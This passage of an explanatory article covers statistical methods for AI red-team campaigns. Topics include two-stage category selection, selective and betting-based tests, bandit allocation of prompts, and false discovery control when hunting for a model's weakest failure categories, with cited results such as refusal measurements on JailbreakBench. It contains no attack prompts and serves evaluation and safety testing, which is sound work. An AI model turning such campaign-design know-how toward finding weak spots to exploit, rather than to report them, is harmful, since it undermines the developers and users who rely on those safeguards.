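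The conditional rate is so high because a useless treatment has to beat a good one to be selected, which usually takes a very lucky first stage. The combination test then counts that luck as evidence. Its correction for five candidates is right only on average and is too weak in the runs where a useless treatment wins. The equivalent in a red-team campaign is a harmless category that is selected for stage two in place of a real weak spot.

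The stage-two-only test doesn't have this problem. Its error rate is at most 5% whichever categories the team selects, because the luck that got them selected doesn't affect the new prompts.

### Correcting for the selection itself

A selective test can use the stage-one data and still limit the selection-conditional error rate, because it compares the result only with what chance would produce when the same selection occurs.

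Goeman and Solari (2022) give a simple example in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*. Suppose a researcher looks only at hypotheses with p-values below some limit λ. If a null hypothesis is true and passes this filter, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and λ, so dividing it by λ gives a valid p-value again. With a limit of 0.1, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.3, which is no longer strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

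The selective test used by Gao and colleagues applies the same idea to data from both stages:

selective p = (1 − Φ(W)) ÷ (1 − Φ(L))

W is the treatment's z-score from the pooled data. L is the lowest value of W at which the treatment would still have been selected, given the parts of the stage-one results that are independent of W. If W is 2.2, the ordinary p-value is 0.014. A narrowly selected treatment might have an L of 1, which raises the p-value to 0.088. One selected by a wide margin might have an L of −1, which raises it only to 0.017.

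For category A, the team can do the equivalent calculation with counts. Suppose the other 11 categories had 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 failures in stage one, and that the written rule breaks ties at random. Category A would then have been selected with two or more failures. With one, it would have tied with four others for the fourth finalist spot and had a one-in-five chance. With none, it would have been dropped. If its true failure rate is 2%, its probability of being selected is 0.264 + 0.2 × 0.372 = 0.339. The probability that it is selected and reaches 22 failures in 500 is 0.00044. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a selective p-value of 0.0013, or 0.005 after correction for four finalists.

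That is the strongest result for category A from any of the valid tests, and it would have needed only 16 failures in stage two. The selective test also had the highest power in the simulations by Gao and colleagues. The table shows how often each test detected the effective treatment in runs where that treatment reached stage two:

| Test | One treatment continues | Two treatments continue |
|---|---|---|
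| Selective | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Closed combination | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Stage two only | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Gao and colleagues don't claim that this ranking always holds. They explain that the selective test benefits from using the exact selection rule, whereas the combination test has to allow for many possible rules. The stage-two-only test does badly here because it discards half of the selected treatment's data. In the shared campaign, it discards a tenth and requires one extra failure for category A.

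### Why a selective test needs a reproducible rule

The calculation for category A depended on knowing what the team would have done if the category had produced one failure or none. If a tester had broken the tie by judgement, nobody would know whether the chance of selection was one in five, and the selective p-value couldn't be calculated. The selection rule therefore has to give a definite answer, or a definite probability, for results that didn't happen. Gao and colleagues stress that recording the reasons for the actual decision isn't enough.

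This conflicts with the FDA draft's preference for methods that stay valid when investigators depart from the planned rule. If a red team swaps in a category because its single failure was alarming, it can still use the stage-two-only test but not the selective test. The selective test can also be unstable when the selection was very unlikely, because the probability in its denominator is tiny and small changes in the data can change the p-value a lot.

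Freidling and colleagues extend the approach so that it doesn't assume a particular distribution for the outcomes. Their selective randomisation test relies only on the random assignment of patients to treatment or control. Assuming the treatment made no difference to anyone, the analyst reassigns the patients by computer many times and keeps only the reassignments that would have led to the same selection. The p-value is the share of these that give a result at least as favourable as the real one.

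They tried the method on data from SPRINT, a large trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. They repeatedly drew 2,000 patients for a first stage, selected the age group that seemed to benefit most, and drew 200 more from that group. In the runs that selected patients aged 80 or over, the selective test found an effect 56.6% of the time at a 10% significance level. A test that used only the second stage found one 30.2% of the time. The first stage was unusually large in this example, so the second-stage test discarded a lot of data.

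An ordinary red-team campaign can't use this test because it has no control group, so there are no assignments to change. A team comparing two versions of a model could use it if it sends each prompt to one of the versions at random. The people who write the stage-two prompts should learn only which categories were selected, since the test assumes that nothing else about the stage-one comparison influences the second stage. The test also doesn't help much if the team uses the stage-one data to draw new category boundaries. Freidling and colleagues point out that when a trial uses its first stage to choose an exact cut-off on a biomarker, few or no other assignments may lead to the same cut-off. The selective test then reduces to a test that uses only the stage-two data.

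### Which error rate suits a report that names one category

Suppose the team reports that the model is weak on fraud, and the developer spends a month retraining it. The developer cares how often such a report is wrong when a campaign has selected fraud. Knowing that the same procedure makes few mistakes when it selects other categories is little reassurance. The selection-conditional error rate is therefore the better one to control for this kind of report. Gao and colleagues take the same view of drug approvals, though they describe it as their own position and not an established principle. Freidling and colleagues argue that controlling this rate lets readers treat the selected hypothesis as given when they interpret the result.

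Goeman and Solari argue for controlling the marginal rate because the same analyst chooses both the selection rule and the final test, so it makes sense to judge the two as one procedure. Any procedure that controls the conditional rate also controls the marginal rate, so the best marginal procedure is always at least as powerful as the best conditional one, and often more powerful. Gao and colleagues found that the selective test had higher power in their simulations, but this doesn't contradict the result, because they compared it with one particular combination test and not with the best possible marginal procedure.

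A variant of the shared campaign shows why a marginal procedure can have more power than a conditional one, and the drawback. Suppose a category advances if it has two or more failures in 50, which happens 26.4% of the time when its true rate is 2%. A marginal procedure can take this probability into account. Each of the 12 categories gets an equal share of the 5% total error, or 0.42%, so the stage-two test can have a false-alarm probability of 0.42% ÷ 0.264, or 1.6%, however many categories advance. With four finalists, a conditional procedure would allow only 1.25% each. But if eight categories advance and all of them have a true rate of 2%, the marginal procedure has about a 12% chance of making at least one false claim. The team would know that it had eight finalists, so it would be odd to report a 5% error rate without mentioning the 12%.

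The marginal rate is reasonable for a team that runs many campaigns and mainly wants to limit how many contain a false claim. An internal screening programme might fit this description, particularly if someone rechecks every flagged category before acting on it. Goeman and Solari also prove that testing on a separate part of the data can be improved in principle, since a team that has confirmed all its selected hypotheses could then test others on the same data. This is less useful in an enriched campaign, because the dropped categories have no stage-two prompts.

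Neither error rate is the probability that category A's true rate is 2% or lower. That probability also depends on how common weak categories are, which none of these tests estimates.

For most red teams, the stage-two-only test seems the best default. It controls both error rates, anyone can check it with a binomial calculator, and it remains valid even if the team picks its finalists by judgement. It discards little data when stage one is a small part of the finalists' data. If stage one is closer to half, a selective test may be worth the extra work, provided the team wrote down a complete selection rule and followed it.

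| Test | Guarantee | Data used | Freedom allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage two only | Marginal and selection-conditional error | Stage-two prompts | Any reason for choosing the finalists |
| Combination test with closed testing | Marginal error | P-values from both stages | Any selection rule or stage-two sample size, with categories, formula and weights fixed in advance |
| Conditional error function | Marginal error | Stage one sets the allowance and stage two supplies the test | Unplanned changes to a written original plan |
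| Selective test | Marginal and selection-conditional error | Both stages, adjusted for the selection | None in the selection, which must follow a reproducible rule |
| Selective randomisation test | Marginal and selection-conditional error | Both stages of a randomised comparison | Any distribution of outcomes, but a reproducible selection rule |

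## Moving the budget after every result

The shared campaign moves its budget only once, after the first 600 prompts. With an automated judge, a team can reconsider the allocation after every verdict, which turns the campaign into a bandit problem. Each category is an arm, each prompt is a pull and each failure is a reward. The rule for choosing the next category has to account for how little the team knows about some categories. A category with no failures in five prompts has the same observed failure rate as one with no failures in 500, but it needs further testing much sooner.

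### Thompson sampling on three categories

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution for each category's failure rate. Before each prompt, the program draws one random value from every distribution and picks the category with the highest value. For yes-or-no results the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If the team starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then its posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) for a category with s failures in n prompts is

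Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), with an average of (1 + s) ÷ (2 + n)

Suppose that after 50 prompts each, category A has four failures, category B has two and category C has none. Their posteriors are Beta(5, 47), Beta(3, 49) and Beta(1, 51), with averages of 9.6%, 5.8% and 1.9%. The next three prompts might go like this:

| Prompt | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Sent to | Verdict | New posterior |
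|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 1.3% | A | No failure | A: Beta(5, 48) |
| 2 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% | B | Failure | B: Beta(4, 49) |
| 3 | 10.4% | 7.0% | 3.1% | A | No failure | A: Beta(5, 49) |

Category B gets the second prompt despite its lower average, because its distribution overlaps with A's and its draw was higher. The chance that a category gets the next prompt equals the posterior probability that its failure rate is the highest. At the start, this probability is about 77% for A, 21% for B and 2% for C. After the three prompts, B's has risen to 36%, mostly because of its one new failure.

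Assuming that every failure rate is equally likely is a poor fit for red-teaming. It gives an untested category a 98% chance of exceeding the 2% threshold, and even after 50 prompts without a failure the chance is still 36%. Starting from Beta(1, 49), which has an average of 2%, lowers these chances to 37% and 14%. Once each category has had 50 prompts, the starting assumption still strongly affects any statement about the threshold, although it has little effect on where the next prompt goes.

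Upper-confidence-bound rules don't use random draws. They score each category by the highest failure rate that its data plausibly allow, and pick the category with the highest score. A category can therefore score highly because it failed often or because the team has barely tested it. The best-known version, UCB1, uses

score = observed rate + √(2 × ln(t) ÷ n)

where t is the total number of prompts so far and n is the number sent to that category. In the example, the second term adds 45 percentage points to every category, giving scores of 53% for A, 49% for B and 45% for C. If A kept failing at 8%, it would get only about ten more prompts before B had a turn. UCB1 makes such a large allowance because it has to work for any payoff between 0 and 1, so at failure rates of a few per cent it stays close to an even split for a long time. An upper limit based on the binomial distribution separates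 the categories better. The upper ends of the usual 95% intervals are 19% for A, 14% for B and 7% for C.

### The best split depends on the goal

To estimate an overall failure rate, a team should send more prompts to categories that make up a larger share of the total and to those whose results vary more. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the split with the smallest sampling error:

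prompts for category h = total prompts × (W_h × σ_h) ÷ (sum of W × σ over all categories)

W_h is the category's weight in the overall rate, and σ_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of a single result when the failure rate is p_h. A category that fails 4% of the time has about twice the standard deviation of one that fails 1% of the time, so it gets about twice as many prompts if the two have equal weight.

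Finding the worst category calls for a very different split. Suppose one of the 12 categories has a failure rate of 5%, another 4% and the other ten 1%, and all 12 count equally towards the overall rate. The best ways to divide 2,400 prompts, with rounded figures, are:

| Goal | Category at 5% | Category at 4% | Each category at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall rate | 370 | 335 | 170 |
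| Find the worst category | 1,140 | 1,100 | 16 |
| Collect the most failures | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

With the Neyman split, the estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, barely better than the 0.25 from an even split. The split for finding the worst category would give 0.66, because ten of the 12 category rates would be estimated from 16 prompts each.

That split comes from a formula for very large samples, so a team shouldn't follow it literally. With 16 prompts each, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the ten 1% categories shows a failure. One failure in 16 is an observed rate of 6%, enough to put that category ahead of the 5% one. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, quotes the statistician Herman Chernoff's warning that this kind of approach is "very coarse for moderate sample size problems". An adaptive rule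 can send a few more prompts to any category with a surprising failure, and these will usually show that it isn't the worst one.

Thompson sampling moves towards the last row of the table because it was designed to collect payoffs. Once one category has a 95% probability of being the worst, only about one prompt in 20 goes to any other category, so evidence on whether a close rival is even worse builds up very slowly. Russo proposes a change called top-two Thompson sampling. The program makes its draws as usual to find a leader, then has a 50% chance of testing it. Otherwise, it repeats the draws until a different category comes out on top, and tests that one. In the example with categories A, B and C, their chances of getting the next prompt change from 77%, 21% and 2% to about 50%, 46% and 4%.

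In a simulation with five options that succeeded between 10% and 50% of the time, ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence about which option was best, and over 250% more to reach 99%. The top-two version needed fewer than half as many measurements as an even split. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes further work showing that tuning the coin's bias can make the method as efficient as possible in very large samples, although a fair coin also performs well.

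### Experiments on finding failures

The closest experiment to a search for the worst category comes from image and text classifiers. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, treated each class that a classifier could predict as an arm and used Thompson sampling to decide which images or texts to label next. They measured how much of the test set they had to label before their ranking correctly identified the least accurate class, averaged over 1,000 runs:

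| Test set | Classes | Random sampling | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 97% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81% | 25% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 54% | 17% |
| SVHN | 10 | 91% | 83% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 8% | 12% |

The gains were largest with many classes to rule out. With 10 to 20 classes, which is closer to a red team's 12 categories, the gains ranged from large to slightly negative. Top-two sampling gave very similar results to the ordinary version here, so its advantage in Russo's simulation may not hold for every problem.

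*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* tested allocation rules on an AI agent that handled airline bookings. It replayed 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 trials per scenario, in 30 random orders. Each time a rule picked a scenario, it received that scenario's next recorded result. Failures scored from 1 point for a botched lookup to 5 for a mistake in an irreversible action. The next table gives each rule's score as a percentage of what an oracle with advance access to every result could have achieved.

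| Trials | Even split | Simple rule | Thompson sampling with scenario features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Nine times in ten, the simple rule picks the scenario with the highest product of observed failure rate and impact score. Otherwise, it picks at random. The Thompson version also uses facts known beforehand, such as whether a scenario involves a payment, to predict which untested scenarios will fail. With 50 trials, the simple rule achieves most of the gain over an even split without sophisticated exploration. By 700 trials, most of the advantage over an even split has disappeared.

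These results probably overstate what a red team would gain. The paper's costs and failures per dollar imply that about 22 of the 50 evenly split trials failed, so a rule had plenty of failures to base its choices on. At a failure rate of 2%, 50 prompts produce one failure on average. The score also counts every repeat failure of the same scenario, so a rule can score well by rerunning a scenario that has already failed.

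Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such repetition in *ProEval*. Their system uses one model to write test questions that another model is likely to get wrong, and UCB1 to choose each question's topic. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, one version of the system found failures on 31% of its maths questions, compared with 7% for questions written without guidance. On general-knowledge questions that required several steps of reasoning, the same version found failures on 26%, compared with 30% without guidance, but its questions were more varied. A team that wants to repair a model may well prefer the more varied set.

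### Experiments on estimating a rate

The gains are generally smaller when the aim is to estimate a rate. Ji and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with random sampling that used the same starting assumptions. Adaptive sampling gave better estimates of each class's accuracy in 11 of 15 comparisons, but usually only slightly better.

Active testing is the general name for choosing which test items to label so that a few labels give an accurate estimate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a cheap model to predict where the model under test will do badly, and sample those items more often. A plain average of the results would be biased, so they multiply each result by a weight:

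weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the number of available items, M is the number the team will label, m is the item's place in the order and q is its chance of being picked at that point. If every remaining item had the same chance, q is 1 ÷ (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Items that were more likely to be picked get less weight. This approach typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling on text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models.

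In one case the method performed poorly because many items in the dataset had wrong labels. Of the 45 items with the largest apparent errors, 75% were mislabelled. A judge's false alarms can cause a similar problem for a red team.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weights of this kind did not improve on random sampling when models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a label. The smaller model often had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the larger model. The method rarely picked those questions, and when it did, their large weights made the estimate unstable.

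Their alternative is to have the cheap model answer each question ten times, sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree, and approximate the Neyman split:

labels for a group ∝ number of questions × (√(p × (1 − p)) + 0.75)

Here p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the constant of 0.75 keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. It also prevents a group that looks easy from getting almost no labels. The method matched the accuracy of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. In one detailed comparison, it reduced the mean squared error by 16% on average. A true Neyman split, which requires knowing the answers in advance, would have reduced it by 17%, so a better split of those five groups can't add much.

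Huang and colleagues report much larger savings, with 8 to 65 times fewer samples needed to get within one percentage point of the true rate. Most of the savings come from using earlier models' results on the same questions to learn which questions models tend to get wrong together. Without earlier results, one version of the method beat random sampling on six of nine datasets. Using results from models that behave differently from the one under test could increase the error up to a hundredfold. A red team could build up a suitable record by rerunning the same prompts on every release, but not if it writes new prompts for each campaign.

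*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats individual prompts as the arms and runs each one many times to estimate how many have a success rate above some threshold. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's success rate is above the threshold, the remaining uncertainty about that prompt is γ × (1 − γ), which is largest when γ is 50%. The paper's rule picks the prompt where one more response should reduce this uncertainty the most. Compared with an even split, the rule needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two tests of AI agents and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench, which compares two models' answers.

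The rule saved no responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all requests nearly every time, so most prompts needed about the same amount of checking. Under the paper's starting assumptions, it takes 38 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, but only nine to be that sure it is above 80%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the rule could quickly classify the clear prompts and concentrate testing on the uncertain ones, which saved 54% to 84% of responses.

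If a red team applied this rule to categories, the result would be almost the reverse of enrichment. With a Beta(1, 49) prior, the probability after 50 prompts that a category's failure rate exceeds 2% is 95% with four failures, 68% with two, 41% with one and 14% with none. The rule would mostly skip category A and test the categories with one or two failures. That makes sense if the team wants to sort all 12 categories as above or below the threshold, but it wouldn't collect many failures or measure the worst category precisely.

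### Why more failures don't mean a higher failure rate

These experiments measured failures found, estimation error, or the number of labels needed to reach a known answer. None measured how often an adaptive rule leads a team to claim wrongly that a category's failure rate exceeds a threshold. A rule can do well on all three measures and still give a team no valid way to make that claim.

The number of failures found in a category depends heavily on how many prompts it got. A category with a 2% failure rate will produce about 20 failures from 1,000 prompts, while one with a 4% failure rate will produce about two from 50. The failure rate across all the prompts is misleading too. When Huang and colleagues selected existing questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash was likely to get wrong, it failed 48% of them, but only 17% of randomly chosen questions from the same set. Only the 17% figure estimates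 how often the model fails on the whole set.

Separate rates for each category are less distorted, but the adaptive allocation can still bias them. An ordinary binomial test isn't valid, because it assumes the sample size didn't depend on the results, so the team needs a test designed for adaptively collected data.

A Bayesian posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the allocation, as Kher and colleagues note, but it depends on the prior. After four failures in 50 prompts, the probability that category A's failure rate exceeds 2% is 99.7% if the team initially treated every rate as equally likely, and 95% if it started from a Beta(1, 49) prior. Neither probability is a bound on how often the team will make false claims over many campaigns.

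### How greedy allocation gets stuck

The simplest adaptive rule is greedy allocation, which always tests the category with the highest observed failure rate. It can get stuck on the wrong category permanently. Suppose category A has a true failure rate of 5% and four failures in its first 50 prompts, while category B has a true rate of 8% but only two failures in 50. A category with B's true rate will have two or fewer failures in 50 prompts 23% of the time. The greedy rule will keep testing A until its observed rate falls to B's 4%. Since A's true rate is 5%, there is a 62% chance that this never happens and B, the worse category, is never tested again, however large the budget is.

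Thompson sampling doesn't abandon a category for good, because even an unlikely category sometimes gets the highest draw. But category C in the earlier example had only a 2% chance of getting each prompt, and that chance can shrink further as the leading category's failures accumulate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* calls a scenario "unexamined" if it has few trials because it hasn't failed yet, and warns against treating it as verified safe.

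A minimum share for every category prevents this. In the shared campaign, the team could reserve a fifth of its remaining 1,800 prompts and divide them equally, so that each category gets 30 more whatever the results. If A's observed rate has settled at 5%, three failures in those 30 prompts would put B ahead, and the greedy rule would start testing it again. With B's true rate of 8%, that happens 43% of the time. A reserve of 60 prompts per category raises the chance to 72% but uses 720 of the 1,800 prompts. If the team records the reserved prompts separately, it can also use them as the even sample for estimating the overall failure rate.

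## Controlling false discoveries while the allocation keeps changing

A test based on betting can be valid even if a program chooses each prompt's category after seeing the earlier verdicts, unlike an ordinary binomial test. Suppose a gambler bets that the model will fail on prompts from one category, at odds that are fair if the failure rate is 2% and unfavourable if it is lower. She can choose when to bet and when to stop, but she is unlikely to make a large profit if the rate is 2% or lower, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is higher.

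### A running bet against a 2% failure rate

The team gives each category an imaginary account that starts at 1, and picks an alternative failure rate that it would want to detect, such as 5%. After every prompt, it multiplies the account by the probability of that verdict at 5% divided by its probability at 2%:

multiplier for a failure = 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5

multiplier for any other response = 0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.969

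If the failure rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the account stays the same on average. If the rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1.

The balance is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. This means the balance can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, so the team needs an e-value of at least 20 for a single test at the 5% level. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, though usually a larger one than a purpose-built test would.

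Category A's four failures in 50 prompts bring its account to 9.3. The 18 failures in the next 450 multiply that by 21.4, so the final e-value is

2.5^22 × (0.95 ÷ 0.98)^478 ≈ 200

The order of the failures makes no difference to this figure.

### Why the team can switch categories and stop early

Suppose the program sends the next prompt to category A because the model has just failed twice there. If A's failure rate is 2%, the next multiplier still averages 1, because the reason for choosing A doesn't change how the model responds to a new prompt. A's balance doesn't change while the program tests other categories. No rule for choosing categories can make the balance grow on average at that failure rate, so the program can use greedy allocation, Thompson sampling or a tester's hunch.

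Two standard results make this precise, and *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) uses both. The optional stopping theorem bounds the average balance at 1 whenever the team stops, even if it stops because the balance looks high. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of the balance ever reaching 20 at 1 in 20, however long the campaign runs. A running e-value that stays valid whenever the team stops is called an e-process.

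*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to check whether a deployed model treats two groups of people equally. An imaginary gambler doubts that it does and bets on each pair of predictions before seeing them. The auditor wants to catch an unfair model early, and this method lets her check the results as often as she likes and stop at the first significant one. Doing that with a conventional test would be p-hacking.

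### The e-BH procedure with 12 categories

An e-value of 20 is enough for one category but not for 12, since each extra category is another chance to get lucky. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, correct for this with a procedure called e-BH, a version of the widely used Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure for p-values. The team sorts its e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest number k for which

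k-th largest e-value ≥ K ÷ (α × k)

where K is the number of categories and α is the false discovery rate that it will accept. It then claims the k categories with the largest e-values. For 12 categories, the requirements are:

| Categories claimed | E-value each needs, 5% false discovery rate | E-value each needs, 10% false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 |
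| 4 | 60 | 30 |
| 12 | 20 | 10 |

Category A's e-value of 200 is enough for a lone discovery at 10% but not at 5%. The other categories' e-values are too low to help much. A dropped category with one failure in 50 has an e-value of 0.55, and even a finalist with 20 failures in 500, only two fewer than A, has an e-value of 30. If another category had reached 120, e-BH would have claimed both at 5%. A's result depends on the other categories because the false discovery rate is a share of all claims, so each claim on a longer list needs less evidence.

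If the team makes R claims, each false one adds 1/R to the share of claims that are false. Every claimed category has an e-value of at least K ÷ (α × R), so 1/R is at most α ÷ K times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most α ÷ K times the sum of the e-values of all categories whose true failure rate is at or below 2%. There are at most K of these e-values and each averages at most 1, so the average false share is at most α. This proof holds even if the categories are not independent.

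The team can't just set K to four because it tested only four finalists in depth, since it chose them using data that are already in their e-values. Wang and Ramdas show that a team can screen its hypotheses however it likes if it then multiplies α by the share that remain. With four of 12 left, α falls from 5% to 1.67%, so a lone discovery still needs an e-value of at least 4 ÷ 0.0167 ≈ 240.

### What the flexibility costs

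Category A passed the two-stage test at a family-wise error rate of 5%. It had 18 stage-two failures and needed 17. With e-BH at a 5% false discovery rate, it would have needed 19, and a finalist with only two stage-one failures would need 21. A category with a true failure rate of 5% reaches 17 failures in 450 prompts 91% of the time, 19 failures 80% and 21 failures 66%. Restarting the accounts at stage two and setting K to four would be valid, but a lone finalist would then need 20 failures.

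The binomial test does better because it uses the exact distribution of a count at one planned moment, while the e-process must stay valid at every moment. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has a false discovery rate far below its target, so it misses real effects that it could have reported without exceeding that target.

Part of the loss comes from rounding. With 12 categories and a 5% target, e-BH treats an e-value of 200 the same as one of 120, and one of 19 the same as zero. Wang and Ramdas recover some of this by "boosting", which multiplies each e-value by a factor chosen to keep the e-value's average after rounding within the limit. They say factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in simple settings. But choosing the factor requires knowing the distribution of the final e-value under the null hypothesis, and a team that stops whenever it likes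 usually doesn't know that distribution.

In return, the team can keep testing after a near miss. Doing so would invalidate the two-stage test but not the e-process, because Ville's inequality already accounts for every later chance to cross the threshold. One more failure within the next 24 prompts would take category A past the threshold of 240, and the chance of that is 62% if its true failure rate is 4%.

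The team can also stop sooner. A category with a true failure rate of 8% reaches 240 after roughly 130 prompts on average, so the team can use the remaining prompts on other categories. Reaching 240 takes about 360 prompts at a true rate of 5% and about 860 at 4%.

Different testers can also combine their results. If the first tester has an e-value of 200 for category A, and a second tester sends fresh prompts from that category to the same model and gets an e-value of 3, the team can multiply them to get a valid e-value of 600. If the two testers' prompts overlap in a complicated way, the team can still average the e-values, though this gives only about 100.

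A team that can fix its sample sizes beforehand should therefore prefer the two-stage test. The e-process is better if the team reallocates its budget after every verdict or doesn't know when the campaign will end.

### Choosing the bet and checking its assumptions

The alternative rate of 5% affects how fast the account grows but not whether the test is valid. The account tends to shrink if the true failure rate is below about 3.3%, even if that rate exceeds the 2% threshold. A category with a 3% failure rate would usually end with less in its account than it started with, and running more prompts would tend to shrink the account further.

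The team can hedge by splitting the initial stake among several alternatives. With equal shares on 3%, 5% and 8%, category A's three accounts would finish at 56, 200 and 1.3, for an average of 86. The average of valid e-values is also valid, but 86 is no longer enough for category A to be the only discovery at the 10% level.

Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the size of the bet as results come in. The bet against 2% fits the same pattern:

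multiplier = 1 + λ × (result − 0.02)

Here the result is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. A λ of 1.53 gives the multipliers of 2.5 and 0.969. The team can change λ before each prompt based on everything it has seen so far, but it can't choose λ after seeing that prompt's verdict. If it looked at category A's 22 failures in 500 prompts and then picked an alternative of 4.4% to match, the e-value would be 243, just above the 240 it needs, but the claim would be invalid.

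Prompts that share a template can inflate the account far more. Suppose the model fails on either all ten prompts from a template or none of them, and it fails on 2% of templates. Each failure multiplies the account by 2.5, so ten failures multiply it by about 9,500, and the average balance after one template is about 190 instead of 1. Making one bet per template fixes this, with the share of its prompts on which the model failed as the result in the formula. The average multiplier at a 2% failure rate is then 1 again, but ten prompts can't move the account more than one prompt could.

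Wang and Ramdas show that if every e-value's average is slightly above 1, the false discovery rate rises by no more than the same proportion. This limits the effect of a small error in the final e-value, but small judge errors in every bet compound into a large one. If false alarms raise a category's measured rate from 2% to 2.5%, the average balance after 500 prompts is about 45. A team making a claim about real breaches should therefore bet against the rate that the judge would report at the threshold. Betting against 2.5% lowers category A's e-value from 200 to 17.

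### Earlier methods for a fixed list

Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, studied almost the same problem that a red team faces with a fixed list of categories. Their program takes a set of arms and a known threshold, and searches for as many arms above the threshold as possible. At each step it samples the arm with the highest upper confidence limit among those it hasn't yet declared above the threshold. In the shared campaign, it would stop testing category A as soon as it declared A above the threshold, which works well for listing weak spots but leaves A's failure rate poorly measured.

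In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, this rule found 95% of the real effects with at most about a third of the samples that an even split needed. It had a similar advantage over splitting samples evenly among the arms not yet confirmed. Their theory suggests that the advantage over an even split grows with the logarithm of the number of arms per real effect. The logarithm is about 2.5 for one weak category in 12 and 6.9 for one in 1,000, so a red team with a short list of categories should expect a smaller gain than a laboratory screening thousands of compounds.

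Jamieson and Jain used p-values that stay valid at any stopping time and applied the BH procedure to them. But adaptive sampling makes the p-values depend on one another, and BH doesn't guarantee its target under every kind of dependence. Their proof guarantees a 5% false discovery rate only if BH is run at about 0.12%. They recommended running it at 5% anyway, because they suspected that the stricter level was needed only for the proof.

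Xu and colleagues reduced this correction to about 1.6% for 12 categories, then removed it by using e-processes with e-BH. The same e-BH step gives the same guarantee whatever rule chooses the next arm, even if several people sample at once or the arms' results are related. In their simulations, e-BH needed about as many samples as the corrected p-value method, or fewer.

### Categories invented during the search

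Both methods assume that the list of categories exists before testing starts. But a tester might read six failures in the fraud category, notice that all of them involve a fictional employer, and propose that as a new category. The new category's account has to start at 1 when the tester writes the definition, and it can include only results from prompts sent afterward.

The team still has to choose K. If K counts only the categories the team happened to test, it depends on the results. Suppose a team tests one new category at a time, sets K to the number tested so far, and stops as soon as e-BH makes a claim at 5%. A claim then requires an e-value of 20 for the first category, 40 for the second, 60 for the third and so on. If every category's true failure rate is 2%, the chance of a false claim can be up to 5% for the first, 2.5% for the second and 1.7% for the third. Over 12 categories,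 the total can reach about 15%. The proof of e-BH fails here because K is small in exactly the runs where an early category had a high e-value by chance.

One solution is to reserve places for new categories in advance. A team that allows for 28 on top of its original 12 sets K to 40, even if it doesn't use them all. A single discovery at 10% then needs an e-value of 400, so category A's e-value of 200 is no longer enough.

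The team can reduce this problem by multiplying each e-value by a weight, which Wang and Ramdas allow if the weights are chosen beforehand and add up to K. If the 12 original categories have weights of 8/3 and the 28 reserved places have weights of 2/7, an original category needs an e-value of only 150 to be a lone discovery, and category A passes again. An invented category would need 1,400, which seems reasonable because the idea for it came from looking at the data.

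A team can also explore freely first, write down a final list, and then open new accounts for everything on it. K is the length of that list, because the team fixed the list before sending any of the prompts that count. But the team loses all the evidence from the exploration, including category A's first 50 prompts.

### How DISCO lets the number of hypotheses vary

A method from Google DeepMind avoids both reserving places and starting again. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) define behaviour discovery as the search for patterns in a model's outputs rather than individual examples. A behaviour is a claim that a statistical test can check. For instance, the null hypothesis might be that when a user asks for a summary of a famous novel, at most 20% of the model's responses exceed 100 words. A discovery algorithm takes a query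 budget and a family of possible hypotheses, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects.

Their algorithm, DISCO, works in rounds:

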